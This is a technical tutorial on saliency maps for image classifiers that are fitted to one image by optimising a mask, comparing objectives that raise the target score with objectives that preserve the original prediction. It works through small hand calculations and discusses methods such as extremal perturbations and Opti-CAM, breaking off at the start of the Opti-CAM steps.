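# Saliency maps fitted to a single image: raising the target score or preserving the original prediction

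## How a saliency map is fitted to one image

A saliency map is a heat map over a picture that marks the parts on which an image classifier's output depends most. People make these maps to find out whether a classifier works for the right reasons. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, describe a dataset in which every picture of a polar bear contains snow and no other picture does. A classifier could label every polar bear in it correctly by detecting snow. Its accuracy would not reveal this, but a saliency map with all its heat on the snow would.

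Many methods compute a saliency map in one step from the classifier's internal signals. The methods covered here instead lay an adjustable mask over a single picture and change the mask little by little until a trained classifier produces a chosen output for the partly hidden picture. The final mask is the saliency map. In tests with users, *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) found that saliency maps were enough to expose biases in simple settings but of little use for understanding models in complex ones.

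### Scores, feature maps and class activation maps

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels and returns one number for each category on a fixed list. The raw number for a category is its logit. Logits have no natural scale, so a last operation, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j))

Softmax computes the probability of class c by dividing exp(s(c)), where s(c) is the logit of class c, by the sum of the exponentials of all the classes' logits. For example, a classifier with three classes might give a photograph the logits dog 6, cat 4 and car 1, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and under 0.01. If hiding the part of the picture that looks like a cat lowers only the cat logit, to 1, the dog's probability rises to 0.99, although the evidence for a dog hasn't changed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan,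 Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits to generate images with a high class score because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' logits.

Between the pixels and the logits, a convolutional network (long the standard design for vision) computes many intermediate grids. Each channel of a layer responds to some visual pattern, and the grid of its responses across the picture is a feature map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, turned these grids into a saliency map. In their networks the logit of a class is a weighted sum: add up each feature map of the last convolutional layer over all positions, multiply by that class's weight for the channel, and add the results. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the same weights can go on first, position by position:

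M(u) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u)

where fₖ(u) is the value of feature map k at position u and wₖ its weight for the class. M is the class activation map, or CAM, and its values add up to the logit (leaving aside a small constant). The grid is coarse, 14 × 14 cells in their version of the GoogLeNet network, so they stretched it to the size of the image.

A CAM takes almost no computation beyond running the classifier. But the method requires a network that ends this way, and Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from existing networks and retrain them, usually losing one or two percentage points of accuracy. The survey in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes later variants that avoid these changes by getting the weights from gradients or from test runs on masked images.

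### The mask, the composite and the loss

A fitted map starts from a mask m, an array of values between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves a pixel as it was and 0 hides it completely. Since the classifier accepts only full grids of pixels, something has to stand in for the hidden part, and that something is the fill: grey, black, noise, a blurred copy of the picture. The two go together pixel by pixel into a composite:

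x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · fill

A pixel with a mask value of 0.3 is thus 30% original and 70% fill. The composite x′ is all the classifier receives.

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method. Earlier work slid a grey patch across the image or greyed out one segment after another. Fong and Vedaldi made hiding a smooth operation, so that gradient descent could adjust every part of the mask at once. Their main procedure deletes evidence until the class score drops sharply. They also described the reverse procedure, which keeps as little of the image as possible while preserving the score.

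Gradient descent needs a single number to bring down, the loss. For nearly all methods of this kind it has the shape

L(m) = output term(x′) + λ₁ · area(m) + λ₂ · roughness(m)

The methods differ mainly in the output term, which depends on the classifier's output for the composite. In a raising objective, this term falls as the target score rises, with no upper limit. In a preserving objective, it grows with any departure from the original output. In a deletion objective, it falls as the target score drops when the selected region is hidden.

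The area cost is the sum or average of the mask values. Without it, a preserving fit has a perfect but useless solution: leaving the whole picture visible. Roughness is usually measured by total variation, here the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. A high total means a speckled mask, whose texture can itself change the classifier's output (an artefact).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the terms, and so determine how much a patch of the image must contribute to the output to stay visible. They have no natural values, and values from one paper do not transfer directly to another. For example, Fong and Vedaldi's area weight of 0.0001 multiplies a sum over the mask, while Dabkowski and Gal's 0.001 multiplies an average. Some methods replace the area penalty with a fixed limit, and some have no roughness term.

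### One fit from start to finish

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) gives pseudocode for the full loop of its method, SEAMS, so it is a convenient example. SEAMS aims to preserve the original prediction, but the loop would look much the same for the other methods, apart from the output term.

The user chooses the output to explain, say the probability of "dog". It need not be the classifier's top answer, so the user could also choose "cat" for the same photograph. SEAMS runs the classifier once on the whole image, stores the result, and does not change it afterward.

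SEAMS has one mask value per pixel, about 50,000 for a 224 × 224 image, and starts with every pixel a quarter visible. Fong and Vedaldi used a much coarser mask of 28 × 28 cells, which they enlarged to fit the image and blurred. They started with the smallest centred disc that lowered the score by 99% when the image inside it was blurred.

Each step begins by forming the composite. SEAMS makes four, each with a new fill that mixes a heavily distorted copy of the image with a blurred one. The classifier processes the composites, and the program compares the outputs with the stored output and adds the area penalty.

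Next comes backpropagation, the routine that in ordinary training computes how the loss would change with each weight of a network. Here the classifier is frozen. The calculation runs back through it without altering anything and carries on, through the composite formula, to the mask. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the mask value at pixel u is

∂L/∂m(u) = g(u) · (x(u) − fill(u)) + the slopes of the area and roughness terms

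where g(u) is the slope of the output term with respect to the composite at that pixel (with three colour channels, add the three products). The product has a consequence that is easy to miss. Where the picture happens to match the fill, the bracket is close to zero and the output term has no pull on the mask. A grey wall under a grey fill will therefore drop out of the map however much it contributes to the classification, because only the area cost and the neighbouring mask values are left to act on it.

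An optimiser then adjusts the mask slightly to reduce the loss, and the loop repeats with a new composite. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps; SEAMS runs 2,000 by default. The final mask, enlarged to image size if it was coarse, is the saliency map. SEAMS masks are nearly black and white, so the region is easy to identify. Softer masks need a threshold, and the choice of threshold also affects the region. Because gradient descent is a local search, it may not find the best mask.

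Simonyan and colleagues had already used this reverse form of training, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input. They let the optimiser change the whole image, which produced pictures of a class in general, as the network had learned it. A mask can only show or hide what is already in the photograph, so the result, artefacts aside, is specific to that photograph.

### Reading one gradient, or training a second network

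A shortcut is to compute the gradient only once. In the same paper, Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of the class logit with respect to every pixel of the intact image, kept the largest magnitude across the colour channels, and displayed the result. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

A gradient map gives the slope of the score at the original image, which can mislead in two ways. Fong and Vedaldi give the example of a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image, so the map contains nothing about that particular image. Deep networks are not linear, but Fong and Vedaldi suspect that a milder form of this problem explains why gradient maps are so diffuse. Sarpong and Commey note that a feature can also matter a great deal and still have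 a gradient near zero, if the score has levelled off around the original image. Fitting a map also uses gradients, but it computes them at hundreds of different composites, many with large parts of the image missing, where the score may no longer be flat.

Fitting a mask to each image is slow. On one GPU, 50 steps of SEAMS took 600 passes forward and back and 4.9 seconds per image, while 500 steps took 6,000 passes and 49.4 seconds. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the real one, took 1.2 seconds in the same comparison. The extra steps did not improve the results on every measure. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels, the average target probability was 79.6% after 50 steps and 73.1% after 500. They attribute the drop to longer fits producing sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels.

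Dabkowski and Gal wanted to make maps fast enough for video, so they trained a second network, a masker, that takes an image and a class and returns a mask in a single pass. As in a per-image fit, the loss favours a small, smooth mask, with the class recognisable in the kept region but not in the rest. However, training adjusts the masker's weights over 250,000 ImageNet photographs instead of adjusting the mask values for one image. With this training alone, the masker ignored the requested class and always covered the dominant object. They fixed this by supplying a false class 30% of the time and using a loss that favoured an empty mask in those cases. The trained masker makes about a hundred maps a second, but each classifier needs its own masker.

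Dabkowski and Gal also argued that their masker produces better maps, because a mask fitted to one image overfits to it and needs so much smoothing against artefacts that it comes out blurry. They have decent evidence. On a test that draws a box around the map and compares it with the real object, their masker failed on 36.9% of images and Fong and Vedaldi's fitted masks on 43.1%. But a map can outline the object neatly without faithfully explaining the classifier, and the ImageNet masker was built on a network already trained to recognise ImageNet objects, so it may find them by itself. To address this worry, Dabkowski and Gal trained another masker from scratch on small CIFAR-10 images, and its maps also looked sensible. Sarpong and Commey still count the masker as an additional model that somebody has to validate, which seems right, because an odd map may be the fault of either the classifier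 or the masker.

The trade-off between training an explainer and fitting each map separately has not changed much since. Once trained, the explainer network in *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) takes 0.016 seconds per map, against 13.6 seconds for a per-image method in the same table. But the network must be retrained for each new classifier, on images representative of what that classifier handles, and Schinagl and colleagues note that such images may not be available for proprietary models. Some per-image fitting still seems to help a trained explainer. Three gradient steps on the image at hand raised its score on a standard test from 0.611 to 0.649 and increased the time per map to about half a second.

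Fitting a mask to one image needs no training data, because the only unknowns are that image's mask values, which don't have to generalise to other images. The fill for the parts the mask hides is a plain colour, noise, or something made from the image itself. The fit uses gradients computed through the frozen classifier, so a service that returns only a label won't work.

### Sufficient and necessary regions

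In a living room at night with two lamps on, either lamp alone is sufficient to light the room. Neither is necessary, since the other would still be on. The electricity supply is necessary but not sufficient, since the room is dark if both lamps are switched off. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines the terms in the same way for sets of possible inputs to a model. A set is sufficient if placing the input inside it brings about the output, and necessary if the output does not occur when the input is outside it.

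For images, sufficiency and necessity are both tested with a mask. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses a mask with ones inside the region and zeros elsewhere to test sufficiency, and swaps them to test necessity. It calls a region sufficient at level δ if the classifier's confidence on the masked image is at least δ times its confidence on the original. For example, if δ = 0.9 and the original confidence is 0.80, confidence on the masked image must be at least 0.72. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also requires the set of pixels to be minimal. Some such condition is needed because the whole image is always sufficient for its own output.

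The two kinds of region can look very different. Dabkowski and Gal fitted both to a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region showed only one seal, mostly parts of its face and whiskers, and the classifier labelled it "seal" with over 90% confidence. The smallest region whose removal destroyed the classification was much larger, because it had to include the evidence for all the seals.

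Trędowicz and colleagues saw the same thing with baskets of strawberries and rows of monitors, where their fitted maps kept one object or a few and hid the others. The classifier may still have used a hidden strawberry, which the area penalty removed because the visible ones were enough. They add that a region is sufficient only together with the fill around it, so a patch that is enough for the class against a blurred background may not be enough against a black one.

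## Choosing the objective: raise, preserve or mix

A photograph shows a dog on grass with a cat beside it, and a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.73. Someone fitting a mask to this photograph might want the part with the most evidence for a dog, or a part that produces the same output as the whole photograph, including the uncertainty about the cat. The output term of the loss determines which of these the mask is optimized for.

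We can work through a simplified version of the picture by hand. It has four regions of equal area, and each visible region adds a fixed amount to the logits for "dog" and "cat", the only two classes.

| Visible part | Dog logit | Cat logit |
|---|---|---|
| Face | +4 | 0 |
| Body | +2 | 0 |
| Grass | +1 | 0 |
| Cat | −2 | +4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Whole image | 5 | 4 |

With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. For the whole image, the difference is 1, so the probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731.

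Real classifiers don't add up regions this neatly, but parts of an image can still lower the target score, as the −2 region does. When Trędowicz and colleagues removed the pixels that some attribution maps ranked lowest, the target probability rose above its value for the whole image, because those pixels had been lowering it.

### The formulas

Write z for the dog logit on the composite and p for the dog probability. A small zero marks the same quantity on the original image, so here z₀ = 5 and p₀ = 0.731. Gradient descent makes the loss smaller, so a raising objective needs a minus sign:

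- raise the target logit: −z
- raise the target probability: −p
- raise the log-probability: −log p

*Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) maximises the logit. The log-probability version, −log p, is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) calls it the obvious candidate for scoring the visible part of an image. Because log p increases with p, minimising −p and minimising −log p give the same best mask when the objective has no penalty on mask area, but the best masks can differ when it has one.

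The preserving objectives all compare the composite with the original:

- preserve the target logit: (z − z₀)²
- preserve the target probability: (p − p₀)²
- preserve all logits: Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ⁰)²
- preserve the whole output distribution: Σⱼ pⱼ⁰ log(pⱼ⁰ / pⱼ)

sⱼ and pⱼ are the logit and probability of class j on the composite, and the sums run over all classes. The last formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows fastest when the composite gives a low probability to a class that had a high one on the original image.

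*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) measures the change in the prediction by squared distance. The term "rate-distortion" comes from the theory of lossy compression. The kept region is like a compressed file, and the change in the output is like the error compression introduces. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives separate formulas for the logit and the probability, and a sum over several outputs for models that predict quantities rather than classes.

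A method's formula is a more reliable guide to its kind of objective than the wording of its description. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to "retain a large value" of the output. A value can be large without being close to the original one, so "retain" does not necessarily mean preservation here. If neither z₀ nor p₀ appears in the formula, nothing ties the result to the original output.

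### What each loss keeps in the example

Suppose for now that each region is either fully visible or fully hidden. There are then sixteen possible masks, and the best one has the lowest sum of output term and area penalty. When the objective is to raise the dog logit, each region can be judged separately. The face, body and grass add 4, 2 and 1 to the logit, all more than the penalty of 0.5 per visible region, so they stay visible. The cat is hidden because showing it would lower the logit by 2 and add 0.5 to the penalty.

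Preserving the dog logit requires comparing combinations of regions. The face and grass together give exactly 5, so their total loss is only the penalty for two regions, 1.0. The face alone misses by 1, for a total of 1.5. The face and body overshoot by 1, for a total of 2.0. The whole image also gives exactly 5, but the penalty for its four regions brings its total to 2.0.

| Output term | Cost per region | Regions kept | Logits (dog, cat) | Dog probability |
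|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise dog logit | 0.5 | face, body, grass | (7, 0) | 0.999 |
| Preserve dog logit | 0.5 | face, grass | (5, 0) | 0.993 |
| Preserve both logits | 0.5 | everything | (5, 4) | 0.731 |
| Preserve dog probability | 0.01 | grass | (1, 0) | 0.731 |
| KL divergence | 0.01 | grass | (1, 0) | 0.731 |

Preserving the dog logit has not preserved the prediction. The classifier was uncertain between dog and cat on the original image, but it gives dog a probability of 99.3% on the composite, because the loss does not include the cat logit and the cat is no longer visible. Preserving the original uncertainty requires a loss that accounts for it.

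Preserving both logits does this, but it needs the whole image. Only the cat region can supply the cat logit of 4, but it also lowers the dog logit by 2, and offsetting that takes all three other regions. The more numbers a mask has to preserve, the more of the image it tends to need. SEAMS masks for a small vision transformer had an average budget of 1.7% of the image when Trędowicz and colleagues preserved one class probability, and 8.6% when they preserved the network's 384-number summary of the image.

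Preserving the probability gives the strangest result, a patch of grass with no dog in it. This happens because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output. The whole image has logits (5, 4) and the grass has (1, 0), which are each 4 lower, so both get a dog probability of 0.731. Kolek and colleagues point out that a squared difference in probability is also unaffected by such a constant, unlike a squared difference in logits. The grass is enough to produce a dog probability of 0.731, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the classifier recognises dogs by grass, which contributes the least of the three regions that favour "dog".

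With two classes, fixing one probability fixes the other, so KL divergence adds nothing to preserving that one probability. With a thousand classes, preserving only the dog probability would let the remaining 27% move from "cat" to "lawnmower", a change that KL divergence penalises.

### The slope beyond the original score

By the chain rule, the slope of the output term with respect to a mask value m(u) is a product:

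∂L/∂m(u) = (dL/dz) · (∂z/∂m(u))

The second factor tells how much the dog logit would change if pixel u became a little more visible. It is the same for raising and preserving. Only the first factor, a single number for the whole image, differs:

- raising, −z: dL/dz = −1
- preserving, (z − z₀)²: dL/dz = 2(z − z₀)

A negative slope means that gradient descent will increase the logit, z. With only the face visible, z is 4, and the slope is −1 for the raising loss and −2 for the preserving loss. Both losses push the logit up, the preserving loss more strongly. With the face and grass visible, z is 5 and the preserving slope is zero. With the face and body visible, z is 6 and the preserving slope is +2, so descent lowers the logit. The raising slope is −1 at every value of z.

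The two output terms therefore rank the pixels in the same order below the original score and in the opposite order above it. When the dog logit overshoots, descent on the preserving objective can lower it by hiding some of the evidence for the dog or by uncovering some of the evidence against it. With the face and body visible, the slope for the cat's mask value is 2 × (−2) = −4 from the output term and +0.5 from the area cost, so the next step makes the cat slightly more visible, which a raising fit would never do.

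The order can also change below the original score when the loss covers several logits, because the slope is then a sum with one term per class, and each class has its own map of helpful pixels.

The gradient of a probability has an extra factor, dp/dz = p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. At p = 0.999 it is about 0.001. At that point, a fit that raises the probability gains almost nothing from more evidence, while a fit that raises the logit gains as much as before. Raising the probability therefore has an upper limit of 1, regardless of the original score.

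### When the original probability is close to 1

If the classifier was already almost certain, preserving its probability is nearly the same as raising it, because the probability can hardly go any higher. The largest possible penalty for overshooting the original probability p₀ is (1 − p₀)², which is 0.072 for the dog and cat picture but only 0.0001 for a picture with p₀ = 0.99.

KL divergence and cross-entropy show the connection most clearly. Their slopes with respect to the logit of class j are

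- KL divergence: pⱼ − pⱼ⁰
- cross-entropy: pⱼ − 1 for the target class, and pⱼ for every other class

Cross-entropy is KL divergence with the original distribution replaced by complete certainty in the target class. If the target's original probability is 0.999, this replacement changes the target's slope by 0.001.

Replacing the cat in the example photograph with something neutral gives the whole image logits of (7, 0) and a dog probability of 0.999. With a penalty of 0.01 per region, preserving the probability with squared error and raising it with (1 − p)² both keep the face. Preserving with KL divergence and raising with cross-entropy both keep the face and body. When the cat is in the photograph, both raising losses keep the same regions as before, but both preserving losses switch to the grass.

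The comparison works only if the two losses have the same shape. At this penalty, the plain −p keeps the face and body, while (1 − p)² keeps only the face, because squaring makes a small shortfall from 1 even smaller. Two published maps might therefore differ because of the shape of their losses, rather than because one method raises the target score and the other preserves the original prediction.

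*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) treats maximising the probability p as just another distance measure, the distance between p and 1. Kolek and colleagues saw no significant difference between the maps this produced and those from three preserving losses, all computed on probabilities, as one would expect if the classifier was confident about the pictures.

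None of this applies to logits, which have no upper limit. Suppose the cat is in the picture and the face adds 10 to the dog logit instead of 4. The whole image then has logits (11, 4) and a dog probability of 0.999. With a penalty of 0.5, the two logit objectives still differ exactly as before. Raising keeps the face, body and grass, for a logit of 13, while preserving keeps the face and grass, for a logit of 11. In an additive model, a mask can raise the logit above that of the whole image only if something in the picture counts against the class.

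### Changing the area cost

The choice of objective is only half of the specification, because each one keeps different regions at different costs.

| Output term | Cost 0.01 | Cost 0.5 | Cost 1.5 | Cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise dog logit | face, body, grass | face, body, grass | face, body | face |
| Raise dog probability | face, body | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Preserve dog logit | face, grass | face, grass | face | face |
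| Preserve both logits | everything | everything | face, body, cat | face, body, cat |
| Preserve dog probability | grass | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| KL divergence | grass | nothing | nothing | nothing |

With an area penalty of 3, the masks fitted to raise and to preserve the dog logit both keep only the face, so comparing them at this setting alone would miss the difference between the two objectives. The masks differ when the penalty is low enough for the one fitted to raise the logit to keep expanding to include more evidence.

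At the higher penalties, the objective of preserving both logits does not preserve the prediction. Keeping the face, body and cat gives logits of (4, 4), which is about as close to the original (5, 4) as can be expected after losing a region. But the dog probability falls from 0.731 to 0.5, so the two classes are tied. When two classes have similar logits, a small error in the logits can cause a large error in the prediction.

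The probability rows are mostly empty because the scales differ. No change in probability can exceed 1, and the squared change between the whole image and an empty mask is only 0.053. When the area penalty exceeds that, hiding everything gives a lower loss. Logits in real networks can change by much more, which is one reason area weights don't transfer from one method to another. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* argues more broadly that the score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so the meaning of their weighted sum is unclear.

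One remedy is to rescale the output term. Kolek and colleagues multiplied the squared change in probability by 100 in their image experiments. In the example, this has the same effect as reducing the penalty from 0.5 to 0.005, and the grass reappears.

Rescaling doesn't help if the right penalty varies between inputs. Kolek and colleagues found this with a classifier of musical instruments. They fitted one weight for the magnitudes of a sound's frequencies and another for their phases (roughly, how loud each frequency is and where in its cycle it starts), using squared changes in the logit. For most instruments, at least one weight came out close to 1, but for mallet instruments they were 0.005 and 0.217. These weights were low because even replacing the whole signal changed the logit very little compared with the penalty, so they don't show that neither kind of information mattered much,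 as low weights normally would. Kolek and colleagues concluded that the penalty may need adjusting for each input, particularly with logits.

Another remedy is to set a tolerance instead of a price. *VISION DIFFMASK* (2023), which trains a network to produce the masks, looks for the fewest image patches that keep the KL divergence within a margin:

minimise area(m) subject to KL ≤ margin

Gradient descent can't enforce the condition directly, so the method adds λ · (KL − margin) to the area and adjusts λ during training. λ grows while the divergence is above the margin, which gives preservation more weight, and shrinks once the divergence is below it, which gives the area more weight. The user chooses how much the output may change, which is easier to interpret than a penalty per pixel. The margin must still be chosen carefully, because hiding everything in the example gives a KL divergence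 of only 0.111. A margin of 0.05 therefore keeps the grass, while a margin of 0.12 keeps nothing.

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the mathematical choices behind it, and that papers should report those choices. For a fitted mask, a paper would have to report at least the output term, whether it uses logits or probabilities, and the area penalty.

### If regions can be partly visible

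So far every region has been either fully visible or fully hidden. Now suppose that a half-visible region contributes half of its usual amount, and that the cost is again 0.5.

Raising the dog logit gives the same answer as before. The loss is linear in each mask value, so it is lowest when each region is either fully shown or fully hidden.

Preserving the dog logit leaves out the grass. The body adds 2 to the logit and the grass adds 1 for the same area, so showing about half of the body takes the logit from 4 to 5 with the least area. The exact solution is the whole face and 44% of the body, with a logit of 4.875. The logit stops slightly short of 5 because the squared error flattens near the target, so showing more of the body would increase the area penalty by more than it reduced the error. The total loss is 0.73, compared with 1.0 for the face and grass.

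The lone patch of grass also disappears, because a face at a quarter of full visibility has the same logits as the grass, (1, 0), and uses a quarter of the area. Grass was selected in the tables partly because the coarse mask had no other way to add exactly 1. A mask with 50,000 pixels can match its target in many more ways, even if each pixel ends up black or white. The objectives still differ, with the raising fit going up to 7 and the preserving fit stopping near 5. Preserving both logits still requires a large area, including the whole face, the whole body, 95% of the cat and 66% of the grass.

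### Mixing the two objectives

It may seem natural to combine the objectives, in the hope of a region that is faithful to the original output and also rich in evidence for the class. The simplest mixture subtracts a bonus for the logit from the preserving loss:

L = (z − z₀)² − βz

where β is the weight of the bonus. Setting the slope 2(z − z₀) − β to zero gives

z = z₀ + β/2

The connection goes further than the position of the minimum. Completing the square turns the mixture into

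L = (z − (z₀ + β/2))² − βz₀ − β²/4

The last two terms don't depend on the mask, so they don't affect the fit. For a single number, mixing is therefore the same as preserving with a higher target. It doesn't combine two kinds of evidence, and anyone who fits such a mixture could state the target directly.

With β = 2, the target in the example is 6. With a penalty of 0.5 and masks again limited to whole regions, the best mask keeps the face and body, which give exactly 6. The best mask changes in steps as β increases. Below 1 it keeps the face and grass, as in pure preservation. Between 1 and 3.5 it keeps the face and body, and above 3.5 it keeps the face, body and grass, as in pure raising.

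The same algebra applies to the probability, where the shifted target is p₀ + β/2. In the example, this target reaches 1 at β = 0.54. For any larger β, the target is above 1 and no composite can reach it, so the mixture becomes a raising objective.

Mixing does something new when the two parts of the loss apply to different numbers. Suppose the loss raises the dog logit but also holds the cat logit at its original value:

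L = (z − 5)² − βz + (s_cat − 4)²

With β = 2, the target is the pair (6, 4). The bonus of 2 on the dog logit alone was enough to drop the cat and the grass from the mask. When the target is the pair, the best mask with a mask penalty of 0.5 is the whole image, because hiding the cat would add a penalty of 16. The best mask leaves out the cat only when β exceeds 9.75.

This version finds the parts of the picture that add evidence for the dog while leaving the evidence for other classes unchanged, which neither pure objective does. It also penalizes lowering the competing logits, which is the way of raising a class probability that led Simonyan and colleagues to prefer logits. The drawback is that in a classifier with a thousand classes, holding the other 999 logits in place could force the mask to keep much of the image for reasons unrelated to the target class.

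### Penalising only a fall

Someone looking for a sufficient region may not mind if the score goes up. The definition in terms of a confidence of at least δ times the original sets a lower limit and no upper one. The corresponding loss is

L = max(0, z₀ − z)²

A one-sided preserving loss is identical to the ordinary preserving loss when the score is below the original, but the loss and its slope are both zero when the score is above it. It therefore doesn't reward extra evidence as a raising objective does, or penalize it as the ordinary preserving loss does.

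In the example with whole regions and a penalty of 0.5 per region, keeping the face and grass gives a dog logit of 5, and keeping the face and body gives 6. Neither falls below the original, so both masks have an output term of zero and a total loss of 1.0. The fit could return either one, depending on the starting mask and the path of the optimiser. Even a tiny bonus for a higher logit would favour the face and body, while a tiny penalty for exceeding the original would favour the face and grass.

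When regions can be partly visible, the tie disappears, and the one-sided and two-sided losses have the same best mask if the fill alone scores below the original score z₀. The losses differ only for masks that score above z₀, and no such mask can be the best. If an overshooting mask is gradually faded to nothing, its score must equal z₀ at some point. The faded mask at that point has no output penalty under either loss and covers less area. The penalty for overshooting therefore affects the best solution only when the mask can't be adjusted to match z₀ exactly, for instance because it is nearly binary and made of large cells. The penalty can still affect the steps gradient descent takes during the fit, and therefore which local minimum it finds.

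Average drop, a common evaluation measure, has the same one-sided form. *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (Torres Figueroa, 2024) defines the drop for one image as max(0, p₀ − p)/p₀. In its example, the probability is p₀ = 0.8756 on the original image and p = 0.7442 on the masked image, a drop of 15%. In the four-region example, the drop is zero for the face and grass, for the face and body, for all three regions that favour the dog, and for the grass alone, so a perfect score on this measure doesn't show whether the objective was to raise the target score or preserve the original prediction.

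## Raising the target score

When the objective is to raise the target score, including any patch that adds to the target logit improves the fit, so something other than the output term has to limit the region. Extremal perturbations fix the region's area in advance. Opti-CAM allows only masks that are combinations of the classifier's feature maps. Information-bottleneck attribution penalizes the information that passes through the mask.

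### Extremal perturbations

An area penalty forces the user to decide how much logit a patch of the image is worth. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Ruth Fong, Mandela Patrick and Andrea Vedaldi avoided that decision by fixing the area. The user picks a fraction a of the image, and the fit looks for the mask of that size with the highest target logit:

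m_a = argmax z(m), subject to area(m) = a

Here z(m) is the target logit on the composite, and area(m) is the average mask value. The fill is a blurred copy of the image. The masks must also be smooth, to make speckled artefacts less likely.

The size comes from a second step. The user sets a minimum logit, z_min, and runs the fit once for each of several areas. The result is the smallest area that reaches the minimum:

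a* = min { a : z(m_a) ≥ z_min }

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi used the logit of the whole image as the minimum and tried areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%.

For the four-region photograph of the dog and cat, the best mask at each size is:

| Area | Best mask | Dog logit |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | face | 4 |
| One half | face, body | 6 |
| Three quarters | face, body, grass | 7 |
| Whole image | everything | 5 |

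The whole image has a dog logit of 5, so the smallest sufficient area is one half. The face and grass cover that area and match the original logit exactly, but the procedure returns the face and body, which cover the same area and have a logit of 6. The threshold only sets the mask's size, and the procedure then picks the highest-scoring mask of that size, not the one that best preserves the original score.

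The last row shows a side effect of fixing the area. A mask that has to cover the whole picture must include the cat, even though the cat lowers the dog logit.

Gradient descent can't enforce an exact area, so the method adds a penalty for missing it. The program sorts the N mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list r of (1 − a)N zeros followed by aN ones:

R(m) = Σᵢ (sorted(m)ᵢ − rᵢ)²

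For a mask with four cells, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and a target area of one half, the sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the list r is 0, 0, 1, 1, and the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. Minimising the penalty pushes the two highest values towards 1 and the two lowest towards 0. A mask with 0.5 in every cell also has an average of one half, but its penalty is 1.00, so a low penalty requires a mask to be nearly black and white as well as the right size. Sorting discards the positions, so the location of the visible cells depends only on the classifier's score and the smoothness requirement.

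The full loss is −z(m) + λR(m). Once λ is large enough to enforce the area, its exact value has little effect on the mask, so it doesn't set a trade-off as an ordinary area weight does. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi started λ at 300 and doubled it twice over 1,600 steps.

One of their examples is a photograph of a porcupine. The best mask that left about 15% of it visible gave a higher score than the whole photograph. In the additive example, this can happen only when the hidden part lowers the class score. In a real network, the blurred surroundings and the outline of the mask can also change the score, so the increase doesn't prove that the other 85% lowered the score for "porcupine". A fit meant to preserve the original prediction would have treated the increase as an error.

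Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi expected larger masks to score at least as high as smaller ones, and this held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. They concluded that the network mostly adds up evidence as more of the image appears. But they compared only areas smaller than a*, where the score is still below that of the whole image, so the drop from 7 to 5 in the last two rows of the table would not count as a failure. With the six areas listed above, an image whose a* is 5% or 10% passes automatically, since it has no two smaller areas to compare.

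The short list of areas also limits the precision of a*. A value of 20% means that the fitted 10% mask was not sufficient, so the smallest sufficient region could be anywhere between 10% and 20%. It could be even smaller if gradient descent missed a better mask.

The series of masks can be informative. At 5%, the masks showed the fretboard of a banjo and the tusk of an elephant, and by 20% they showed more complete objects. However, each mask is fitted separately, so a larger mask need not contain a smaller one.

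Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* fits a single area of 10% for 800 steps by default. The result is the best tenth of the image that the fit could find, which may not be enough to reach the original score. To get a*, the user has to supply a list of areas and apply the threshold.

The code also offers a "contrastive" reward, the target logit minus the highest logit of any other class. In the example, hiding the cat raises the dog logit by 2 and lowers the cat logit by 4, so the difference rises by 6. The contrastive version therefore rewards hiding a competing object even when that object has no effect on the target logit.

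### Opti-CAM

Extremal perturbations can also select channels instead of pixels. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi gave each of the 528 channels in a middle layer of GoogLeNet a mask value, multiplied each channel by its value, and ran the rest of the network on the result. In one example, 25 channels were enough to reach the original logit. This fit has only 528 unknowns, but it switches off channels and leaves the image unchanged.

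Opti-CAM also fits one number per feature map, but it uses the numbers to build a mask for the image. Zhang and colleagues released it in 2023, and the journal version appeared in *Computer Vision and Image Understanding* in 2024. The classifier processes the intact image once to produce the feature maps Aₖ, which then stay fixed. Each map has an adjustable number uₖ, and every step of the fit does the following:

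1. Blend the maps: S = Σₖ softmax(u)ₖ Aₖ
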